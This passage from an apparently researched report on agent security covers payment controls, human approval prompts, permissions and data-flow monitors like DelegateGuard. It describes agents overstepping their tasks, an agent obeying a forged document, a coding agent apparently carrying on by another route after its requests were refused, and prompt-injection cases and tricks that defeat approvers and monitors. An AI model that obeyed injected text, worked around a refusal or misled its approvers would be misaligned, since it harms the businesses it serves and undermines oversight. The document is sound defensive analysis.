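Two-person release requires one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. This rule still works against an agent that invents a supplier or tries to pay an obviously wrong amount, provided the agent cannot approve its own payments. It also prevents an attacker who takes over only the agent's account from sending money.

The rule is much weaker when the approver sees only what the agent has prepared. In the payables case, the clerk was a second person but looked at the same false record as the agent. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, each person contributes something different, and the worker who records a delivery has seen the goods. An approver of an agent's work also needs some evidence the agent did not supply, such as the supplier's confirmation of a new account. Stern approved purchases for the vending machine, and it still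 ended up with a PlayStation, but a journalist's behavior in a playful trial is weak evidence of how a finance clerk would perform. The next section covers how well people review agents' actions in general.

A company can check a change to a supplier's bank details by calling the supplier on a number it already has. In *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, Peta-Gaye Hardy (2026) describes a transfer for a real invoice from a real supplier, with only the account number changed. The request came from the managing director's own email address and mentioned a genuine earlier conversation. Nobody called to check. Hardy, a consultant, does not name the company, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence of how well call-backs work.

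Of the safeguards companies built for employees, the call-back probably survives best, because it does not depend on how convincing the email was or on who read it. But it has some conditions that matter more with an agent:

- The number must come from a record that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise an attacker could first send a false change of telephone number and change the bank details a week later.
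- The employee must make the call. The FBI warns that criminals use cloned voices to request payments, so an incoming call from someone who sounds right proves little.
- The payment system must hold the change until the employee records the result. An instruction telling the agent to wait is not enough, as the forged board papers showed.

A company could let an agent call the supplier to confirm the account number. The company would still get information from outside the email, but the agent would have to judge whether the answer was adequate, and a person on the line could try to persuade it. An employee could be persuaded too. It would be safer for the supplier to confirm the number through a login the supplier set up earlier, because the agent would then have nothing to judge.

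### Spending limits

Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit without using a language model, so persuading the agent does not raise the limit. This makes limits one of the easiest safeguards to carry over from employees to agents, though a limit restricts only the quantity it measures.

Claudius's $80 limit applied to each order, so twelve orders at the limit would have cost $960, almost its entire starting balance. The limit also didn't apply to the prices Claudius set, so Claudius could give away all its stock without exceeding the limit. An agent's $50 refund limit has the same weaknesses if an attacker can request hundreds of refunds or ask for store credit instead.

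Some evidence suggests that losses move in this way. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial of Claudius in the company's own offices. After Seymour Cash became its supervisor, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic was changing other parts of the system too, so the supervisor may not have caused all of this. The results still suggest limiting the total value that can leave the business in a day, whatever the transaction is called.

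Payment limits do little against the payables fraud, because the company owed the supplier the money and the payment was for the expected amount. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop the company from paying its bills. A temporary limit on payments to a supplier's newly changed bank account would be more useful, because it would cap the loss until the real supplier has had time to complain.

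### Training and deterrence

Companies train employees to recognise suspicious requests. The nearest equivalents for an agent are further model training and better instructions. Anthropic found that better instructions helped reduce Claudius's unwise discounts, and that requiring it to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer was among the most useful changes. An improvement to an agent reaches every copy at once, whereas a company has to teach each new employee.

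The results are less dependable, though. The second version of Claudius correctly identified a forged document and still obeyed it. Anthropic suspects that many of the agent's problems came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers more like friends than like people it was doing business with. A company can give a new employee the same warning about pushy customers, but the employee will usually also understand that giving away the stock could get them fired.

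That fear is part of deterrence, which works even less well on agents. An employee who steals may face dismissal, prosecution and disgrace, but an agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and a threat of punishment is only another instruction to it. Deterrence can still influence the people around the agent, such as an employee who might ask it to delete a log or a manager who might give it too much access to save time.

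To deter those people, a company must be able to find out who was responsible. The agencies recommend assigning responsibility for an agent's errors in advance and recording each grant of authority. They also describe a scenario in which several agents jointly approve a payment and nobody can later tell which decision caused the error. Records help only after the event. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, has a similar limit, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Its records can show what information each party to a disputed transaction received, but they don't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

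Separation of duties also relies partly on deterrence. A dishonest employee who needs an accomplice has to approach a colleague, who might refuse and report the attempt. An attacker who needs two agents can send both the same message, and neither agent has anything to lose by being caught.

### Do two agents on the same model count as two reviewers?

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The agencies do not require the agents to use different models. Whether this omission matters depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

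Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction q of fraudulent payments, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss a given fraud with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of frauds and their mistakes are independent, the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0 and only 1 percent of frauds get past both. If they always miss the same frauds, ρ is 1 and 10 percent get past both, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The share is 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5.

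Anthropic's trial gives no value for ρ, but it does give a reason to expect a high one. The company found that Seymour shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", which it attributed to the two having the same underlying model. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, so the ratio doesn't measure how often Seymour was wrong.

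In a clearer case of a shared mistake, both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance. Neither had taken into account a 1958 US law that prohibits such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan after an employee told them about the law.

Using different models should make their failures less correlated, but probably not independent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's deceptive emails usually worked on other companies' models too. And if two different models read the same false supplier record, neither can find the real account number.

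Two agents on the same model can still be useful if they have separate credentials, because an attacker who steals one agent's key cannot complete a transaction that needs both. The agents can also have separate jobs. The agencies suggest dividing a system into roles, such as a reader that takes in information and an actuator that carries out actions. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, and attributed this partly to the agent's clearly separate role.

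A company should therefore count the two agents as separate actors when guarding against a stolen key, but as little more than one reviewer when guarding against a convincing lie. For a change of bank details, the second reviewer should be a person or a system with its own source of information about the supplier.

### A new risk or an inherited one?

Security specialists disagree about whether agents create a new risk or inherit the one companies already face from insiders who misuse or mishandle their legitimate access. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, saw the Instagram takeovers partly as a case of the existing risk. Goldin told Krebs on Security that criminals can talk human support staff into giving them access to an account, and that chatbots are just as ready to help and as easy to trick. But Goldin also called chatbots an "interesting new attack surface"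 and expected many more such attacks.

The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* argues that human support agents would not have created this weakness, because they would have verified the caller's identity before adding an email address.

That is too confident, because some human agents would have checked but others would have believed the caller. Losses from business email compromise show that employees often accept a false identity. Meta also explained that the check was missing from conventional code. If human staff had used a tool with the same bug, the software would not have stopped them from making the same mistake, though a careful employee might have noticed that the address was new.

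The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, since agents are IT systems and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. They compare a compromised agent to an insider who uses legitimate access to steal data or disable defences. But they warn that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, and that threat lists may leave out attacks that only agents face.

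Part of the disagreement comes from the word "insider", which covers both disloyal employees and loyal ones who are tricked. The agents in these cases resemble the tricked employees. Background checks and the threat of dismissal are aimed mainly at disloyal employees, so they do little here. Call-backs and well-formed transactions work better with agents because they guard against false information regardless of who receives it.

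The strongest argument that agents create a new risk is that criminals can reuse an attack on an agent more easily than one on a person. The Instagram trick worked repeatedly until Meta disabled the tool, but a bug in any automated reset page would have been just as easy to exploit repeatedly. The danger may therefore come as much from removing people from the process as from using a language model.

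To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare losses from the same process when employees run it and when agents do. Neither the FBI's figures nor the incidents of 2025 and 2026 allow that comparison. In the meantime, the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude approving payments, changing suppliers' bank details and restoring access to accounts, unless a person or separate system makes the final decision.

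## Does asking a person to approve each action prevent harm?

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask someone to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them. The approver often knows what the user or the company wants, information that a permission check lacks. But this helps only if the approver can tell what the action will do and is still paying attention when a harmful request arrives.

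### The auditor example

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case in which the request is accurate and still misleading:

1. A user has an agent reconcile invoices from suppliers and tells it that the external auditor may receive only summary totals.
2. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions.
3. Following them, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
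4. The agent asks the user to approve sending report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the user approves the request, the auditor receives the information the user had said to withhold.

This is a cumulative violation, which a person can recognize only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself. If the agent had asked to send the file to a prohibited recipient, for example, the address alone would have been reason to refuse. Highlighting the recipient in the approval prompt helps with local violations but not with cumulative ones.

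A careful user who opened report.csv would see the raw rows and could catch this violation without knowing the history. But if the user had told the agent to leave one supplier's invoices out of the totals, opening the file would not reveal whether the agent had complied, because a total does not show which invoices went into it.

### Four ways of asking

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions after two practice trials, for 960 decisions in total. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps. Half of the proposed actions violated the user's restrictions, some on their own and some only in combination with earlier actions.

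| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's original instructions and all earlier steps as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
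| Consequence ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the ledger quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact transfer. It also shows, above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the steps that support this. The user then judges whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

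Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. But decisions took more than twice as long, and participants found the work more demanding and refused more legitimate requests.

The key comparison is between the log and the ledger, which contain the same facts and differ only in presentation. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. But each set of 120 decisions came from only 20 people, and one trusting person can account for several bad approvals. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. The adjusted difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8.

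Under the model, the true difference has a 95 percent probability of lying within that interval. The ledger might prevent nearly 20 unsafe approvals in every 100 unsafe requests, make no difference, or cause almost 4 more. The estimate favours the ledger, but 20 people per group were too few to establish that reorganising the evidence helps. The effect on legitimate requests is also uncertain. The adjusted difference is −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The evidence that the ledger saves time is somewhat stronger, since the interval for the time saved, about 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero.

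The ledger did not reduce approvals of violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain a consequence that passes through several files. However, the approval rate of about 23 percent was slightly below the overall rate for each interface, so these cases were not unusually hard. With so few decisions, the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

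The ledger in the study was always correct, whereas a company would depend on software to trace where each file came from. Participants also had an unusually good reason to stay alert, because every second request was harmful.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on it in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

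Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the conventional prompt. The gap could have several causes, since the two studies used different people and tasks. One likely reason is that six of the 12 requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw only one harmful request in a whole session. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test, and harmful requests are probably even harder to catch there.

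Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. This contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with one command among hundreds. However, people who approve most prompts are not necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless, and they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a risk.

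Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative, with some reports involving both.

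Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the number of prompts users would otherwise face, which can reach hundreds in a session. The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user had little basis for a decision. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because they come from reports that people chose to publish, and someone who refuses a bad command usually has nothing to report.

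Some software practitioners also say they approve requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

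The survey's respondents described their own behavior and were not randomly sampled, and the share who said they read carefully looks high compared with Anthropic's experiment. The survey is more useful for showing which requests people examine more closely. Three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. An attacker would therefore do best with a request that looks routine, such as sending a report to an auditor.

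Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may approve out of habit or to meet a deadline. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on an "always allow" button widens an agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them again. An approval that someone gives because they are tired can therefore still apply to later actions.

A person who refuses a request also can't always tell whether the agent has complied. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals.

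### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid many approval prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

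Yan compared three designs:

| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group assisted by a model, but that difference was not reliable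 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants decided little in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both overreaching actions involving it without blocking anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never".

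People who had written rules approved more of the actions they were asked about, but the reason is unclear. They may have felt protected by the rules, much as warnings increased some participants' trust in HAT-Lab, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect because these participants were asked only about actions that their own rules sent to them for approval. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked.

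In the group assisted by a model, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half. People can therefore approve overreaching actions even when an automated filter correctly flags them for review.

Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, which weakened the random assignment. The result still held among participants recruited before then, with a difference of 25.0 points between that group and the group that decided on everything. A more serious problem is that Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, even if the participant wanted it. Someone who wants a lounge pass can reasonably approve one, so some of these approvals were not mistakes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that approval prompts fail to keep an agent to its task than that they fail to protect users from unwanted actions.

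### Binding approval to the exact effect

Even an alert approver can be misled if the agent writes the description of its own action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes two conditions for a meaningful approval. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already similarly require a payer's authentication code to be tied to the amount and the payee.

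Many products do not meet the second condition. Of eight approval mechanisms in which Kodathala and colleagues could test it, four allowed the action to change between approval and execution. Their own design, Agent Step-Up, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control.
2. The gateway converts the action and all its inputs into a standard description, Δ, and stores it.
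3. It computes a short fingerprint, h = H(Δ). The function H makes it practically impossible to find a different description with the same fingerprint.
4. It writes an approval card from Δ and displays it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message tied to h and to that particular request.
6. The gateway runs the stored action once. If the agent submits a changed version, Δ′, the gateway finds that H(Δ′) ≠ h and refuses.

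Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds an attacker as a hidden recipient. The agent's description mentions only the boss. The gateway's card lists both recipients because it takes them from the outgoing message. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

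Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30 percent of requests when they relied on the agent's description and 98 percent when they relied on the card. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests shown on the card, but mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

No people took part in these tests, so the results do not show how often an employee would notice the extra recipient. The simulations of human approvers depend on assumptions about how people read. When the agent lied about its action, a simulated approver who checked the card against the task let through 54 percent of attacks if the agent had written the card and 3 percent if it had not. The better card did not help a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation. Flooding the approver with requests succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of simulated attempts, despite limits on how many requests the agent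 could send.

Confirming actions on a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. However, the experiments never gave the attacker control of that computer's display, which is when a separate device should help most.

Binding works well against local violations, because the card accurately shows the recipient, the amount and the other inputs. It works less well against cumulative ones. In the auditor example, the card would correctly show that the agent is about to send report.csv to the auditor, but not where the file's contents came from. The ledger adds that history, and Hossain and colleagues' design also ties the approval to the exact inputs. With either design, the clerk in the payables case would still not learn that the new account number belongs to a thief. More generally, an approved action can have effects that the approver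 was not shown.

### When approval is worth its cost

A prompt is worth its cost when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time and of the good work the reviewer refuses. This can be written as

p × c × L > t + (1 − p) × f × d.

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful request, and L is the loss if that request goes ahead. Reviewing a request costs t, the reviewer refuses a legitimate request with probability f, and each such refusal costs d.

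Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour uses the ledger and performs as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did. Each decision takes 33 seconds and costs about 55 cents, and the reviewer refuses 76 percent of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and we ignore wrongful refusals, review saves money when a harmful action would cost more than about $730. If fatigue cuts the refusal rate for harmful requests to 5 percent and decisions take just as long, that threshold rises to about $11,000. A tired reviewer would probably decide faster, but would also be less likely to notice anything.

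The calculation treats c as fixed, but c probably falls as the number of prompts rises. A prompt about a trivial action therefore takes the reviewer's time and also makes them less likely to catch a serious action later.

Reversible actions need fewer approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the system held the changes for the user to review in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The user still has to review the final changes carefully, but makes one decision after seeing the results instead of many decisions in advance. This does not work for payments, sent emails or disclosed passwords, which a company often cannot take back.

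Automated review can handle much of the routine work, but it misses some harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Wang and colleagues argue that some of these judgments depend on things only the user knows, which even a better model could not infer.

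Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it found that people missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. The advice and the finding are hard to reconcile unless the review is a separate, deliberate task rather than another prompt in a long session.

For the payables agent, a change to a supplier's bank details deserves a person's review. Such changes are infrequent, mistakes are expensive, and the reviewer can phone the supplier for evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Sending company data to an outsider also deserves review, provided the reviewer can see where the data came from. Sorting the day's mail does not, and a clerk who has to approve every message will have less attention left for checking changes to bank details.

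## How much can narrower permissions and data-flow rules prevent?

A company can depend less on tired reviewers if it limits what an agent can do. Narrower permissions limit which actions the agent can take, while data-flow rules limit which information may influence those actions and where information may go. Ordinary software can enforce both, so an attacker who has steered the language model still has to get past them.

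### Least privilege for an agent

To apply least privilege to an agent, a company has to give it its own identity and credentials that expire soon, so that a thief has little time to use them. The company also has to set permissions for the current task instead of the agent's whole job, and check every tool call as the agent makes it, including the actual recipient, record or amount.

Setting permissions for each task is probably the hardest part. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with an Android app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and others can check that list against the code. An agent, however, receives its task as a sentence. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent only needs enough access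 to the user's account to open that issue and write in the comment box.

The user may then ask for a summary of the same issue, a task that needs no write permission. But the agent has now read the issue, which could contain an attacker's text, and that text could influence any software that uses the conversation to determine the new permissions. Clearing the agent's context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

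The payables agent could receive permission to edit only one supplier's record, and only while it processes one notice. An attacker could not then use the agent to change other suppliers' records, or to change the same record again later. The attack with the false notice would still work, because it requires only the one edit that the agent is allowed to make.

Permissions for single calls also don't limit the combined effect of many permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on this combined effect as one of two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

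### What current systems lack

In an analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi asked which protections would still work if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote. They derived eight requirements and checked four widely used products against them. By default, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better.

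| Requirement | MCP's authorisation rules |
|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person | Partial |
| Authority can only narrow at each handover | Missing |
| A stolen credential is useless elsewhere | Partial |
| Credentials soon expire | Met |
| Keys change automatically | Partial |
| A cancelled permission stops working everywhere | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Missing |
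| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partial |

These ratings are rough, and MCP's ratings for keys, cancellation and logging differ in another table in the same paper. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls. They ran only LangGraph; for CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. Developers can add protections that the defaults lack.

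Dantuluri and Sundi examined nine existing standards and credential types and found that none covers all eight requirements, although each requirement has a known solution. For example, any holder of a macaroon, a type of credential, can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. There is no standard way to combine these solutions when one agent hands work to another. Existing rules also go unused. They cite a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40 percent of 7,973 public MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

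Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that issues a narrower credential at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could take all 8,100 available actions with a broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the narrower one.

They also report that the program blocks confused-deputy attacks, which they define as misuse of authority that the agent properly holds. But a check on authority can stop such misuse only if the attacker's action falls outside the narrowed grant, so it would not stop the payables edit, which falls inside the grant.

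Official guidance is still at the planning stage. In a concept paper released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how companies should issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still inviting comments in November, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). It had published a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description.

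NIST staff have begun a series of blog posts on the subject, with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. NIST (2026) also finished guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from attackers. The guidelines help against credential theft, but an attacker who steers an agent can use its permissions without stealing a credential.

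### How DelegateGuard narrows a grant

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete design for agents that delegate to other agents. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains injected instructions for the second agent to send the restrictive clauses to an outside web address.

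DelegateGuard is a program outside the language model that must approve every action that moves data. Each agent's authority takes the form of a grant,

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

| Part | Meaning | The formatting agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| h | Holder | The formatting agent |
| p | Purpose | Formatting, as part of summarising the contract |
| L | Labels of the data it may handle | Confidential contract text |
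| O | Operations | Transform and transmit |
| S | Sinks | The reply to the user |
| d | How many further handovers it may start | Fewer than the orchestrator may |
| r | Whether someone has revoked the grant | Not revoked |

When an agent proposes an action, DelegateGuard compares the action's details (marked a) with the grant. It allows the action only if all of these hold:

hₐ = h, pₐ ⪯ p, oₐ ∈ O, Lₐ ⊆ L, sₐ ∈ S,

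and nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it in the chain. The symbol ⪯ means "the same as, or part of". The outside web address is not in S, so DelegateGuard refuses to send the clauses there.

The purpose test only compares names, so it doesn't establish why an agent is acting, and an agent could declare an acceptable purpose for a harmful action. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tried this, the attacker gained nothing because the limits on labels and sinks still applied.

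When a parent agent creates a child grant, DelegateGuard enforces attenuation by requiring that

p_child ⪯ p_parent, L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent, d_child < d_parent.

The orchestrator cannot add the outside address to the formatter's sinks, because its own grant doesn't include that address. The chain must also end, because d falls at every handover. Revocation cascades, so cancelling the orchestrator's task cancels every grant made from it. Without this, an agent waiting in a queue could later act for a task that no longer exists.

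All of this depends on the first grant, which a trusted program called the adapter creates from the user's request. In the prototype, the adapter uses templates to do this. In a real deployment, it would also draw on company policy and the user's confirmation.

### What the tests found

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide injected text and three kinds of violation. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every one.

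Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules. Every attack used a sink outside the grant, tried to widen a grant or used a revoked one. The high rate of bad proposals is weak evidence about today's best models, but the blocking doesn't depend on which model a company uses.

In a harder test, agents exchanged messages over several turns and tried again after a refusal. The test used Qwen2.5-7B for 45 attacked runs and 45 ordinary ones. Without protection, 38 of the attacked runs (84%) leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 (20%) did, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks.

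All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow. Each of the five workflows had nine attacked runs, so every attack on code review succeeded and all the others failed. The 0.20 leak rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the test. A company whose agents post mostly in public places could expect a much higher rate, and one whose agents never do could expect a lower one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences in 450 runs of scripted agents.

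| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard prevented no more leaks than a fixed list of allowed sinks. It did better in ten other tests, where an agent tried either to act after someone had cancelled its task or to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the fixed list permitted them. A company with one agent and no delegation may get much of the benefit from the fixed list alone.

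### Why some leaks remain

Suppose a software project has found a security flaw and is keeping it secret until users can install a fix. An agent reviews the fix and posts its comments in a public repository. Injected text in the code leads the agent to post a full description of the flaw.

| What DelegateGuard compares | Useful comment | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Review agent | Review agent |
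| Purpose | Code review | Code review |
| Operation | Transmit | Transmit |
| Label | Embargoed flaw | Embargoed flaw |
| Sink | Review comment | Review comment |

The two columns are identical, so the program must give both comments the same answer. Proposition 1 in the DelegateGuard paper generalises this to any monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of what an agent sends. According to the proposition, if a sink is authorised and visible to outsiders, some run delivers arbitrary secret content through it with the monitor's permission.

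The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with a secret, leaving everything else unchanged. The monitor doesn't check the text, so it permits the new message too, and an outsider reads the secret.

This reasoning is sound if the secret can be sent under the same labels as the harmless message. Suppose the agent has also read a password labelled "credential", and the grant doesn't include that label. If trusted software attaches the labels, the monitor blocks the password because of its label, without inspecting the content. The word "arbitrary" is then too strong, because the proof covers only secrets whose labels the grant allows. If the agent declares its own labels, it can leave out "credential", and the original claim holds.

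In the paper's design section, trusted connectors attach the labels and agents cannot drop them, but in its adaptive attacks, an untrusted agent declares the labels. The embargoed flaw leaks either way, because the review agent's grant includes the flaw's label. The proof assumes that the agent already has the secret, so withholding secrets it doesn't need still helps.

Limiting how much can be posted would make it harder to post the full description, but one sentence naming the vulnerable function might be enough for an attacker. Moving the review to a private repository works better. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every legitimate sink as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero. If the comment has to be public, someone must decide whether its text is safe to release. The monitor that inspected text prevented every leak, but it had a planted marker to look for, which real secrets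 seldom contain. Even with that advantage, it blocked most of the ordinary work.

### How data-flow designs choose actions

Unlike DelegateGuard, CaMeL and FIDES (both from 2025) control what influences an agent to propose an action. Both build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed, in which one language model plans and a second, with no tools, reads untrusted material.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL applies the pattern. Suppose a user wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague:

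1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
3. The quarantined model summarises the notes. It cannot call a tool, so an instruction hidden in them cannot send anything.
4. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
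5. Before each tool call, the interpreter can apply a policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people entitled to read it.

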